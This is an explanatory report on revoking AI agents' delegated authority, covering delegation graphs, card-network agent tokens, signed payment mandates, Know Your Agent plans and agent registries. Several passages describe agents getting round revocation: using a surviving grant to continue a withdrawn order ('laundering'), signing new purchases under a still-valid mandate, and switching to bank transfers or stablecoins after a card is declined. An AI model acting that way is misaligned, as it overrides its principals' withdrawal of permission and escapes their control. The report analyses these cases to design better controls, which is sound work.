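Withdrawing a delegation removes authority from exactly those agents whose every path used it. An agent with a path that avoids the withdrawn delegation keeps its authority. The mathematics is standard graph theory, as Liu and colleagues say. Their contribution is to use it as the test of what an agent revocation system should do, and to design the signed evidence a shop would need to apply that test.

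### Stopping too many agents, or too few

If the purchasing agent withdraws its grant to the ordering agent, no agent should lose authority over the trade account. The ordering agent and the delivery agent below it can still act through the fleet agent. A system that cancels everything downstream of the withdrawn grant would stop both of them, which is called over-revocation. The partner's decision about one agent would then prevent the hire company's brake pads from arriving.

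The opposite mistake, under-revocation, can happen when the purchasing agent delegates to the pricing agent, which then delegates to the freight company's agent. If the purchasing agent withdraws the pricing agent's grant, the pricing agent and the freight agent should both stop, because neither has another source of authority. But the firm's system may list only the agents the firm runs. If it cancels only those agents' grants, it stops the pricing agent but not the freight agent.

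During an attack, revoking too much authority is usually safer than revoking too little, but operators who expect a kill switch to break a partner's business will hesitate to use it.

### Two withdrawals at once

The purchasing agent and the fleet agent might withdraw their grants to the ordering agent at the same moment, for instance because both businesses have heard of a fault. Suppose a program checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph. When it checks the purchasing agent's withdrawal, the ordering agent still has the fleet agent's grant, and when it checks the fleet agent's withdrawal, the ordering agent still has the purchasing agent's grant. Each result is correct for one withdrawal alone, but the combined results identify no agents to stop, even though the ordering and delivery agents have lost all their authority.

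The solution is to remove the whole set of withdrawn grants, *R*, before making the new list:

*reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)*

Handling the requests one after another also works if the program updates the graph in between. The mistake occurs only when the program calculates the effect of each withdrawal without accounting for the other.

Liu and colleagues tested how often combining the answers for separate withdrawals fails. They generated 200 random graphs of 80 nodes and sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants, with the grants in each set leading to the same agent. The combined answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They chose sets likely to produce such misses, so this is not an estimate for ordinary withdrawals. But an organisation may well withdraw several such grants together when it shuts down a project or discovers that a signing key has been stolen.

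### Replayed workflows

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building workflows out of several agents. Liu and colleagues ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times and extracted 2,000 signed delegations from the resulting 500 traces, or records of what happened. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent, and in eight of those, the sharing crossed organisational boundaries.

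They then withdrew grants one at a time and compared the results of several methods with the VERA rule.

| Method | Exactly right in 1,960 withdrawals | Shared agents kept running in 320 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| VERA rule | 100% | 320 |
| Cancel everything downstream | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cancel only within one organisation | 49.0% | Not reported |

VERA's score was perfect by definition, because its rule also defined the right answer. In the 320 cases, the shared agent had another valid grant, so any method that cancels everything downstream was bound to stop it. The 20 runs of each combination were deterministic, so probably only 16 of the cases were different.

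Sharing occurred in about half of the combinations, which suggests that designers of revocation systems can't treat it as rare. But this is weak evidence of how common it is, because the team chose the workflows. The team also examined the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people and found shared nodes in 31 of 47 graphs. Those graphs show the order in which a program's steps can run, and a step is not necessarily an agent with its own permissions. Neither source includes a record of a company withdrawing a grant in practice.

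The figures were larger in random graphs of 100 to 2,000 nodes, where cancelling everything downstream stopped agents unnecessarily in every sampled withdrawal. The average ranged from 5.9 agents in the smallest networks to 79.7 in the largest. The program that generated these networks normally connected each new node to two or four existing ones, so almost every agent had more than one source of authority. The figures are a stress test of how far unnecessary stoppages can spread and don't measure how often they happen.

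### When one surviving grant is not enough

Under the VERA rule, any one valid path is sufficient. That fits the trade account as long as either business can authorise any order. If the businesses agree that both must approve orders above $1,000, the rule gives the wrong result. After the purchasing agent withdraws its grant, the ordering agent should lose the right to place those orders, even though the fleet agent still supports it.

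*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists every minimal set of roots that can authorise an action. A small order has two such sets, {firm} and {hire company}, while a large order has only {firm, hire company}. If the firm withdraws, every set that includes it is removed, so small orders can continue under the hire company's authority but large ones cannot.

Liu and colleagues also leave out cases in which the paths carry different limits. Such cases are likely because delegators can narrow the authority they pass on. If the firm's path allows orders of up to $2,000 and the hire company's path allows only $500, the ordering agent should keep working after the firm withdraws, but with a $500 limit, which a list of agents that should stop cannot show.

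Work already under way raises another difficulty. Suppose the purchasing agent had told the ordering agent to buy forty wheelsets before the firm withdrew its delegation. Under the VERA rule the ordering agent still has authority from the hire company, so it might use that permission to continue the firm's order. Zhu and Wang call this laundering. They require a record for each task of the grants it relies on. When one of those grants ends, the task must stop unless a new decision moves it to another grant that is sufficient by itself. The hire company would presumably not approve the firm's order, so the ordering agent would have to stop.

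In their tests, Zhu and Wang scheduled an action and then cancelled the task behind it. In both cases that relied on cancellation alone, the system acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still took effect. They stopped the action only when they also blocked it at the point where it would take effect. The tests used a small program with no outside services, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

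### What the marketplace has to know

To apply the VERA rule, the marketplace needs to know who granted what to whom, not just who currently has permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why with two cases. In the first, an organisation authorises a manager agent, which authorises a second agent to export data. In the other, the organisation has also authorised the second agent directly. Both agents have permission in both cases. When the organisation withdraws the manager's grant, the second agent must stop in the first case but may continue in the other.

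The extra record is small. Choi and colleagues prove that with *N* agents and one permission, a system may need at least *N(N − 1)/2* bits to distinguish delegation histories that look the same today. For 20 agents, that is 190 bits, or about 24 bytes. The risk is that an ordinary permissions table leaves this information out and nobody notices until they need it to carry out a withdrawal.

An agent's memory is a poor guide to whether it still has authority. Choi and colleagues gave four AI models short extracts of event histories and asked whether an action was still allowed. The histories came in pairs with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. The models got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs when they had only the extracts. When the researchers also supplied a trusted decision on the same question, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. An agent should therefore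 ask a system that holds the full record whether it still has authority.

If different companies hold parts of that record, the marketplace needs proof that nobody has left anything out. In Liu and colleagues' design, a claim that the pricing and freight agents should stop must include one valid path for each agent that continues, a signed list of all the grants each stopped agent ever accepted, and a signed roster of everyone who had authority before. The marketplace checks that the continuing and stopped agents together match the roster, and that every remaining grant to a stopped agent comes from another stopped agent. An attempt to cut off the ordering agent by hiding the fleet agent's grant would fail because the ordering agent's signed list would show that grant.

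For each revocation in a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype found the affected agents in about two milliseconds and verified the proof once, in less than half a second. But the proof was about 69% as large as the full signed graph, so companies would still have to reveal much of how their agents work together.

The proof also depends on conditions that the marketplace can't check for itself, including whether it has received the latest withdrawals. The answer is exact only for the withdrawals it has seen.

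The design also works only if the organisations sign honest records. It detects forged signatures, missing grants and an old log presented as new. It does not handle a company that signs contradictory records, for example by showing the marketplace one list of accepted grants and a bank another. This might be an acceptable risk among partners with contracts, but it is a large gap when the organisations are strangers.

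### When the agent itself is compromised

Withdrawing one grant is the right response when one party no longer needs an agent. But if an attacker has taken over the ordering agent, every grant made to it should be withdrawn at once, including the hire company's. The delivery agent then loses its authority too, unless somebody has authorised it separately.

Under VERA, only the organisation that signed a grant can withdraw it, so the firm can withdraw the purchasing agent's grant but has to persuade the hire company to withdraw the fleet agent's. The software company that runs the ordering agent could revoke its key, and the marketplace could block it from the account, so they are probably the better ones to call during an attack.

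South distinguishes between revoking a compromised agent's access and removing its identity. An agent that has lost only its access may still have a registration and trusted connections that an attacker could later revive. Full removal means deleting the identity, telling every connected organisation, taking the agent off their access lists, and transferring or closing whatever it owned.

The reason for a withdrawal can matter even when nobody has attacked the agent. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes Hagström and colleagues' classification of eight ways to revoke. If an employee moves to another job, the permissions they gave colleagues should probably survive, and whoever revokes the employee's grant can reissue them directly. If the employee abused the permission, those grants should usually be revoked too. A revoker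 can also deactivate grants without deleting them, which makes it easy to restore them all after a suspension.

The VERA rule corresponds to a weak global delete in the classification. "Global" means that the loss passes down the chain, and "weak" means that grants from other parties remain. Suppose the purchasing agent also authorised a stock agent, which in turn authorised the ordering agent. If the purchasing agent stops trusting the ordering agent and withdraws only its direct grant, the ordering agent can still act under the stock agent's grant. A strong revocation would cancel that grant too, because the stock agent gets its own authority from the purchasing agent. It would leave the fleet agent's grant in place. A VERA user could get the same result by naming both grants, but would have to know about the second one.

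### Designs that give every token one parent

Several proposals model delegation as a tree, in which each grant has exactly one parent. The March 2026 draft of *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) combined chains of this type with cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one grant also withdraws every grant below it. Liu and colleagues used an early version of APS as their example of this approach.

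The criticism applies to a tree of agents, but less to a tree of tokens. The ordering agent could hold one token from the purchasing agent and another from the fleet agent, each with its own parent. Revoking the purchasing agent's token would invalidate the first and leave the second working, without anyone calculating a graph. Separate tokens would also make laundering harder, because the agent has to choose one for each order and the marketplace can see which business authorised it.

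The delivery agent's token would fail if the ordering agent had made it from the firm's grant, even though the hire company still authorises the ordering agent. The delivery agent would then stop unnecessarily until the ordering agent made it a new token from the hire company's grant. This seems acceptable in exchange for a simpler system, provided the agents notice the failure and can repair it.

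In Pidlisnyi's version of 28 September 2026, APS now specifies that revoking a delegation invalidates every chain that depends on it, and that independent chains are not combined. An agent with a separate chain could presumably keep using it. Like Asor's, the draft is an individual proposal, and it states that no IETF working group had a charter for AI agent identity or authorisation when it was published.

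## What payment networks can switch off

Most schemes for withdrawing delegated authority are still drafts, but card networks can already refuse an agent's payments because online card payments normally pass through their computers. Visa and Mastercard now offer card tokens for agents, and Visa has begun to vet the agents too. The bicycle firm therefore has more ways to stop its purchasing agent than to stop an ordinary card, which also makes it easier to choose the wrong one.

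### A token for one agent and one card

Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agents that shop, lets a customer give an agent a token instead of a card number. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. When it launched Agent Pay, Mastercard described a small textile company whose agent pays an overseas supplier with a token for a virtual company card. The bicycle firm wants much the same arrangement.

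Before an agent can obtain tokens from Visa, the company that provides it must register with its legal name, website and a business or tax number. The company also needs Visa's approval to move from testing to live use. A customer then adds a card to the agent, and the bank that issued the card may ask the customer to confirm this, for example with a one-time code or in the bank's app. Visa gives the company a reference to the new token, so the company doesn't have to keep the card number. The customer also sets up a passkey, a secret key on a phone or computer that the customer unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. If this step fails, the agent can't submit purchase instructions unless Visa has approved an exception.

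The token links one card to one company's agent, and the passkey links the customer's approvals to one device. Neither identifies a particular running copy of the agent. If thousands of firms use the same purchasing agent, all the copies share one registration, although each firm has its own token.

Spending limits come from the purchase instruction, which the customer approves separately. Suppose the firm's owner tells the agent to buy up to four wheelsets from the parts marketplace for no more than $1,200. A purchase then runs as follows.

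1. The owner confirms the instruction with the passkey, and Visa stores it.
2. The agent finds two wheelsets for $580 and asks Visa for payment details for that amount at that shop.
3. Visa verifies the agent's signature through its Agent Registry Service and compares the request with the stored instruction.
4. The agent passes the payment details to the marketplace, either through a programming interface or by filling in the guest checkout as a person would.
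5. The marketplace sends the usual authorisation request. Visa compares this with the agent's request and, if they match, forwards it to the card bank, which can still refuse.

A Visa executive, Nelsen, described the same order of events in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Visa loads the instruction into its network, and a payment goes to the bank only "if everything matches".

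Requiring an agent to return to Visa for every purchase is much safer than letting it keep a card number. If the agent's permission is withdrawn, the change can take effect at its next purchase without any shop having to download a revocation list.

But the comparison needs a reliable way to identify shops. The agent may know the marketplace by its web address, while the marketplace's bank identifies it by a merchant number. Visa acknowledges that it needs a way to match the two. If the matching is too loose, an agent with permission to buy from one shop might pay another, and if it is too strict, Visa will refuse purchases that the customer wanted. Visa also says the programme is still in development and its features may not be available in every market.

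### Cancelling the instruction or the token

The narrowest form of revocation is to cancel the purchase instruction. The agent's software sends Visa a cancellation request with the instruction's ID number. *Cancel a Purchase Intent*, Visa's documentation for a pilot, also requires the request to include details of the device and of how and when the cardholder proved their identity, so that a stranger who learns the ID number can't cancel someone else's instruction.

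The procedure suits a customer who has changed their mind better than one who has lost control of an agent. The company that provides the agent sends the request and must have kept the ID number, which Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* instructs developers on the same platform to do. If attackers have taken over the company's systems, or nobody there answers, the bicycle firm can't rely on this procedure. The owner may also have trouble if the phone holding the passkey has been stolen.

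The owner might cancel the instruction after the agent has collected payment details but before the shop requests authorisation. It is also unclear whether the payment would then fail, because Visa says it compares the shop's request with the agent's earlier request for payment details.

The bank that issued the card can suspend or cancel the token without involving the agent's company. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* describes how this works for a lost phone. The customer rings the bank and gives the last four digits of the card. Staff look up the card, find the references for all its tokens, and suspend the one on the phone. The bank can restore the token if the phone turns up, or delete the token if it doesn't. Mastercard wrote the guide for phone wallets, but a bank could handle an agent's token similarly. The firm could then stop the agent's card payments and keep using its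 plastic card, if the bank's staff could tell which token belonged to the agent.

The network or bank refuses the token from the next payment onwards, as it would a cancelled card. According to Mastercard's *Manage Tokens*, Mastercard can also notify a business that holds a token when the token's status changes to cancelled, suspended or active. A similar notice to the agent's company could stop the agent from repeatedly trying a token that no longer works.

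Two features described in Mastercard's guide could lead a bank to leave a token active by mistake. The delete command has a setting for removing the token from the customer's app. If the bank's software sets this to "true", the token disappears from the phone but stays active on Mastercard's platform. The customer would reasonably assume that it no longer worked. The guide also explains how a bank can move all of a card's tokens to its replacement when the old card is about to expire. This creates the same problem as the updater. If the firm replaces its card because of a faulty agent, the bank has to exclude the agent's token from the move.

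Companies between the agent and the card network add their own controls. Crossmint, which provides payment tools for agent developers, lets a customer save a card, register an agent and give it permission to make certain purchases with that card. Crossmint warns in *Remove Cards* that removing the saved card only prevents new permissions, and that existing ones work until they expire. To stop the agent at once, the customer must revoke each permission or permanently delete the agent.

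Keeping these operations separate makes sense because a customer may want to change cards without interrupting an order. But a customer alarmed by forty wheelsets will probably remove the card first, and with Crossmint that would not stop the agent from buying. A single button that revoked all the agent's permissions and then let the customer choose which to restore would be safer in an emergency.

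### How a shop recognises an agent

A shop that receives a valid token will probably get paid, but it may want to know earlier whether a visitor to its site is a legitimate agent or a hostile bot. Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose in October 2025. It developed the protocol with Cloudflare, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, a method under development at the IETF that lets automated visitors sign their requests to websites.

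In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker says that Visa first checks that an agent meets its standards for trust and reliability. Each approved agent then gets its own signing key, and there is another check when the agent visits a shop.

1. The agent's software combines selected parts of its web request, such as the shop's address and the time, into one text and signs it with the secret key.
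2. It sends the request with the signature, a list of the parts it signed and the address where the shop can find the matching public key.
3. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it received and gets the public key from the directory or from a saved copy.
4. It uses the key to verify the signature. If anybody has altered the signed parts, the check fails.
5. It also makes sure that the signature is recent and that nobody has used it before.

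Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* covers how requests are signed and checked. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, which describes the sample code, explains that each signature is valid for a single use. This prevents a thief from reusing a recorded request, but a thief who steals the secret key can sign as many new requests as they like. Somebody then has to remove the matching public key from the directory.

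How soon shops notice that a key has been revoked depends on how long they keep saved copies. *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, by the stablecoin company Eco, describes a Visa-run directory that shops "cache aggressively", with updates on a published schedule. Eco also claims that the network can revoke a compromised operator's keys within minutes. Both can be true only if the saved copies expire within minutes or shops get a separate warning. Visa's getting-started guide gives no maximum age for a saved key.

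Removing an agent's key stops shops from recognising the agent, but may not stop it from buying. Many shops let anybody check out as a guest, and Visa expects agents to fill in guest checkout forms. Shops that don't check signatures would notice no difference, while those that do might turn the agent away or treat it as an unknown visitor and still accept its payment.

A valid signature shows a shop only that the request came from an agent that Visa approved. The signature would look the same if the bicycle firm had stopped using its copy of that agent an hour earlier.

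### Removing an agent from the network

Visa's strongest action is to end the agent's registration. Visa verifies the agent's signature whenever the agent asks for payment details, so an agent without a valid registration should not be able to start a new Visa payment, even at a shop that never checks signatures. This is more useful as a kill switch than removing a key from shops' copies of the directory, because Visa does the check itself.

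Ending the registration is also far too broad a response to most faults. The registration belongs to the company that provides the agent, so ending it would cut off every customer. That is right if someone has stolen the company's signing key, but excessive if one bicycle firm has given its own copy of the agent bad instructions.

The range can be broader still where an intermediary, which Visa calls an agent enabler, connects several agent companies to the network. Only the enabler has a registration number, so if Visa withdrew it, all the companies would presumably lose access, including those not at fault. Visa could avoid this by refusing only the requests linked to the company at fault, since the enabler has to include a company identifier with each request. Visa's getting-started guide explains how companies join, but not when or how Visa removes them.

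Visa has announced two more products that could affect an agent's standing, the Agentic Directory and Agent Score. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* says they are part of an attempt to help shops and banks judge whether a purchase comes from an approved participant. A directory could support revocation if Visa deleted entries promptly and shops checked it often. A score is less suited to revocation because each bank or shop has to choose its own cutoff. PYMNTS does not report how an agent would be removed from the directory or how its operator could challenge a bad score.

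### What the purchasing agent has left

The table shows what the bicycle firm's agent could still use after each type of withdrawal, assuming that its card token is from Visa.

| What someone withdraws | What should stop | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase instruction | New card payments under that instruction | The card token under other instructions, the marketplace account, the bank connection and the wallet |
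| The card token | All payments with that token | Tokens for other cards, the marketplace account, the bank connection and the wallet |
| The agent's registration with Visa | New Visa payments by every customer's copy of the agent | Tokens from other card networks, the marketplace account, the bank connection and the wallet |

The last three permissions in the right-hand column never change, because the card network isn't involved in them. If the agent still has an instruction to find forty wheelsets, it might respond to a declined card by ordering on the marketplace's credit terms, paying the supplier by bank transfer or sending stablecoins. A helpful assistant would try another payment method after a refusal, so this can happen without any malice on the agent's part.

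### Signed proof of what the customer allowed

Some newer protocols record the customer's permission in a signed file separate from the card. Such a file could in principle cover several payment methods, so withdrawing the permission might stop the agent from using any of them. The protocols are better developed for granting permission than for withdrawing it.

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent with Google in March 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), an overview of the draft specification, describes a chain of up to three levels of signed files. The first is a credential that identifies the customer and the card and lasts about a year. The customer uses it to sign a mandate for the agent, for example to buy a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. If the customer wants the agent to act alone, the mandate can last from 24 hours to 30 days. The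 agent then signs the final details of each purchase in two files, one for the payment network and one for the shop, which last about five minutes.

The five-minute limit gives little protection against a rogue agent, because the agent can sign new files for as long as the mandate lasts. If the bicycle firm signed a 30-day mandate and dismissed the agent after two days, the mandate would stay valid for another 28 days. The limits on price and shop would still apply, and the card bank could cancel the token behind the mandate. Mastercard's overview does not mention revoking the mandate itself, and it lists key management as out of scope, although a companion document on security covers key management.

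Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is similar. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which will continue to develop it. Under AP2, a customer who won't be present for the purchase signs an "open" mandate with conditions, such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent "closes" the mandate by adding the details of an actual purchase.

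AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a shop or other verifier to check the chain of signatures, make sure that the agent hasn't changed any details the customer had fixed, and test the purchase against every condition. If the verifier doesn't recognise a condition, it must refuse. The rules include no step for checking whether the customer has withdrawn the mandate, and none of the four standard error messages means "revoked". In one example the mandate expires after an hour, which would at least limit how long it could be used after the customer withdrew it.

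AP2 mandates could be made revocable. A mandate may contain any standard field from the credential format it uses, and that format has a field for pointing to a status list. An issuer could therefore link a mandate to the kind of list that Looker and colleagues designed. But shops would have to check the list, and AP2's verification rules don't include that step.

AP2 also relies on the agent to keep track of what it has spent. After a purchase, the verifier returns a signed receipt and the agent reduces the remaining scope of the mandate, often to nothing. A compromised agent could skip the reduction and show the same mandate to another shop.

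The first version of AP2 covers payment methods such as credit and debit cards. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, bank transfers and digital currencies are on the roadmap, and a code sample is already available for x402, a protocol that programs use to pay in stablecoins. If this work succeeds, the purchasing agent might need a mandate for most of the ways it spends money. Revoking the mandate would then stop much more of the agent's spending than cancelling a card token would, provided that every recipient insisted on a mandate and checked its status. The agent could still use its wallet key to pay any recipient that didn't.

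A mandate also becomes harder to withdraw as more organisations accept it, because more of them need to be told that the customer has cancelled it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a system designed to work across wallets, platforms and other payment networks.

Ant International, the Singapore-based company behind the Alipay+ payment network, launched its Agentic Mobile Protocol in April 2026. The German e-commerce trade publication etailment describes it as a protocol for digital wallets and "super-apps", which combine payments with services such as shopping and transport. etailment's report does not cover how a customer or wallet company revokes an agent's authority.

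### The Know Your Agent framework

On 10 September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would work on making their checks on agents compatible. These Know Your Agent (KYA) checks, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, cover who an agent is, whom it represents and what it may do. The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* reports that card networks, wallets, agent platforms and marketplaces should be able to recognise trusted agents from one another's systems.

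Under the plan, each agent would be traceable to a validated operator, such as a cardholder or a company. The networks would share standard requirements for certifying agents, so an agent company could avoid going through much the same checks three times. They would also monitor identity and transaction data continuously, so that certification depends on how an agent behaves after it has been admitted.

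The networks would not have to accept one another's decisions. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* quotes the joint release as "preserving each network's own verification and decisioning processes". The announcement described aims but, according to etailment, included no technical specification, timetable or body responsible for certification. Etailment also cites the news site Forkast, which pointed out that the companies had not addressed liability or disputes over mistaken purchases, and asked whether the framework would be open to others or mainly benefit established networks.

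Continuous monitoring implies that an agent could lose its certification, but none of these reports mentions any arrangement for the network that discovered the fault to tell the other two, or any deadline for doing so.

This omission would matter more once the networks began to rely on one another's checks. Suppose Visa certifies the company behind the purchasing agent, and Mastercard admits the agent after a shorter check because of that certificate. Visa later discovers that thieves have the company's signing key and ends the company's registration. If Mastercard isn't told, it will keep accepting the agent because of a certificate that is no longer valid. If Mastercard had done its own full check, it would at least have its own evidence about the company. A framework that makes agents easier to admit but no easier to remove could increase the damage one bad agent can do.

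If Mastercard automatically copied Visa's decision to withdraw an agent, it would run the same risks as copying a bank's block. Visa could instead be required to report the withdrawal and the reason for it, and Mastercard could suspend the agent for an hour while it looked into the report.

### Singapore's plans for banks

The three companies are developing their framework through BuildFin.ai, a platform that brings together financial institutions, technology companies and researchers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, convened the platform. The announcement referred specifically to payments in Singapore, so it is unclear when other countries might use the results.

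MAS's own project, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), concerns controls on agents while they are operating. MAS and industry companies published a white paper in July 2026. By October they had followed it with working code that anyone can experiment with, which MAS released through the Future of Finance Institute, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026).

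On 19 November MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced the next phase. He advised consumers not to give agents the login details for their financial accounts, and said a bank can't tell whether an agent using them has the customer's full authority or is following its instructions. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reports that MAS will develop a common KYA protocol for exchanging information between customers' agents and financial institutions. The protocol would identify the agent and the customer it represents, and give the bank information about the agent's authority, mandate, origin and reliability. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel.

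This could help with the problem Wells Fargo described, in which a customer withdraws an agent's authority without the bank knowing, but only if the protocol kept the bank informed after the bank had admitted the agent. Chia spoke of using the information to set the terms of access. According to The Straits Times, the lessons he drew from SAFR's first phase concerned clear limits, proof of identity and authority, and stronger controls for agents with more discretion. They did not include a procedure for suspending an agent or telling other institutions about it.

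Even without such a procedure, a separate channel would be a real improvement, because a bank could close it without changing the customer's password.

MAS will also set up a sandbox for controlled trials with the Future of Finance Institute. In one use case, a company's agent will monitor its cash balances and upcoming bills and move money between accounts using tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company will set the agent's mandate, while each bank will set its own controls and its terms for accepting instructions. In the other, customers' agents will make payments with tokenised deposits or stablecoins. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* also reports Chia's view that agents are at an early stage but could spread rapidly.

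The stablecoin trials may be the most relevant to a kill switch. The bicycle firm's agent holds its own wallet key, so no organisation can refuse its payments in advance. In the sandbox, a bank or payment company will verify the agent's identity and authority and apply its own risk controls before carrying out a stablecoin payment, so it can refuse the payment, as a card bank can. This will work only if the agent has to go through that company and doesn't hold a key that can move the coins directly.

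### First pilots

In July 2026, Visa reported the first live payments by agents in Europe, with more than 30 banks taking part, according to etailment. In November, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) described two pilots that test know-your-agent (KYA) checks between businesses.

Visa is working with BILL and Billtrust, whose software helps companies pay and collect invoices. An agent acting for a buyer starts a payment for an approved invoice. Billtrust, on the supplier's side, uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. Because the invoice is already approved, the agent doesn't need to choose suppliers or negotiate prices, which limits what a faulty agent could do.

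In the other pilot, the South Korean card company Hyundai Card worked with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card's agent managed euros in an account in Frankfurt and could ask to exchange currency when the balance made it necessary. For each request, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed in advance. Kinexys's own agent could then carry out the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it.

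This arrangement nearly meets the conditions that make card cancellation work. Hyundai Card controls the mandate, and Kinexys checks it at the time of the request. If Hyundai Card withdrew the mandate and Kinexys always consulted the current version, the next trade would fail. Daly does not report that either pilot tested a withdrawal. The Kinexys trial had only one agent on each side, so Hyundai Card would have had one organisation to notify. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys said that later phases will connect one agent to many, so notice of a withdrawal may have to reach all of them.

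## Agent registries and the problem of a common identifier

The organisations that the bicycle firm's purchasing agent deals with have no shared name for it. An agent registry, a directory that links agents to their keys, operators and current status, could provide one. But its members would first have to agree on what the name refers to, because that determines what a block stops.

### What a shared list would name

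Suppose the purchasing agent orders forty unwanted wheelsets, and the marketplace reports the incident to a shared list. The marketplace could name any of five things in its entry.

| The list names | A block would catch | It would wrongly stop | How to get a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running copy | One process | Nobody else | Restart the software |
| A key | Every copy that signs with it, including a thief's | Other customers, if the provider uses one key for all of them | Generate one in under a second |
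| A software version | Every copy with the same fault | Everyone whose copy works properly | Change a line of code |
| An operator | All of the firm's agents, including future ones | The firm's well-behaved agents | Register another company |
| A user | Every agent that acts for that person | Someone whose agent an attacker took over | Open a new email account, or forge an identity document if the registry asks for one |

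The best thing to block depends on what went wrong. If the mechanic gave one copy bad instructions, the firm can stop that copy and nobody else needs to act. If a thief has the key, the list should name the key, so that the firm can replace it and carry on. Blocking the operator makes sense when the firm is dishonest or ignores warnings, but is a harsh response to one bad order.

The software version is a poor identifier for a ban. A dishonest operator can report a different version, and two copies of the same version can behave differently if they have different instructions or tools. The version works better for identifying affected software in recall notices to honest operators.

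A registry can hold several of these identifiers in one record. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) proposes a registry that gives each agent a permanent ID and stores its current key, its earlier keys and the person or organisation accountable for it. The operator can change the key without changing the ID, so a ban on the ID still applies after a routine key change, and a firm whose key is stolen keeps the agent's history.

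The accountable party is probably the most useful part of the record for a shared list, but it is also the least finished. It can be an email address or an organisation's short name, and the draft marks it for further work. The record also has only two statuses, "active" and "revoked", so a firm cannot use it to show that an agent is temporarily frozen.

Even a permanent ID applies only within one registry. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's IDs begin with the registry's own web address, so an agent that registers with two registries has two IDs, and a ban on one ID won't cover the other. South warns that if vendors each develop their own identity system, an agent may need dozens of identities to operate.

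### Returning under a new identity

New identities can be very easy to create. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't misconduct, but banning one has little effect on someone who still has 87 others.

A list of banned agents deters a cheat only if a new identity costs more than the cheat can take before the next ban. The expected profit from one identity is roughly

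*g − f − pD*

where *g* is what the cheat takes before the ban, *f* is the registration fee, *D* is a deposit and *p* is the chance of losing it. Suppose a cheat can take $500 each time. If identities are free, the profit is $500 and the cheat will keep coming back. A $10 fee barely changes this. With a $1,000 deposit and an even chance of losing it, the cheat can expect to lose $10. But if the registry can prove only one case in ten, the deposit has to exceed $4,900 to have the same effect.

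Registration fees are more effective against fraud that needs many identities. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers repeatedly and uses the extra identities to vouch for itself, so that it looks to a shop like a popular supplier with many satisfied customers. At $10 per registration, 10,000 false customers would cost $100,000.

With an approved list, the shop refuses every agent by default and accepts only those on the list. A banned agent that changes its name has to get through admission again before it can return. This is a large improvement over a banned list if admission involves a real check, but only a small one if anyone can join automatically.

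The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools, illustrates the problem. It used a method that lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South criticises this method for creating large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or company, and for letting an attacker overload a server with registrations.

The most durable remedy is to link each agent to a verified operator. A ban on the operator then also covers any agent it registers later, and a hundred agents with the same operator count as one source when they recommend one another. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each person only one root credential, from which all their agents' identities would derive. They acknowledge that the usual proof of identity, such as government documents, phone numbers and credit cards, is hard to check on a large scale. A determined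 fraudster can still use a shell company or somebody else's documents, but this takes more time and leaves more evidence than generating a key.

### What admission costs small developers

These measures also cost honest people money, and the burden is greatest for small developers. If each agent needed a $1,000 deposit, a student testing twenty agents would have to lock up $20,000, an amount that a large software company would hardly notice. The registry could charge one deposit per operator instead, but it would then have to verify operators, because otherwise a cheat could pose as one operator and register a thousand agents with a single deposit.

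Verification is awkward for open-source software. Anyone can download and run OpenClaw, an agent framework released in January 2026, for free. Its developers can't vouch for users they don't know, so each user would have to register as an operator. Someone who wanted an agent to check them in for a flight might first have to send identity documents to a registry. Volunteers who publish an agent without forming a company could also fail a check that requires a business number, as Visa's does.

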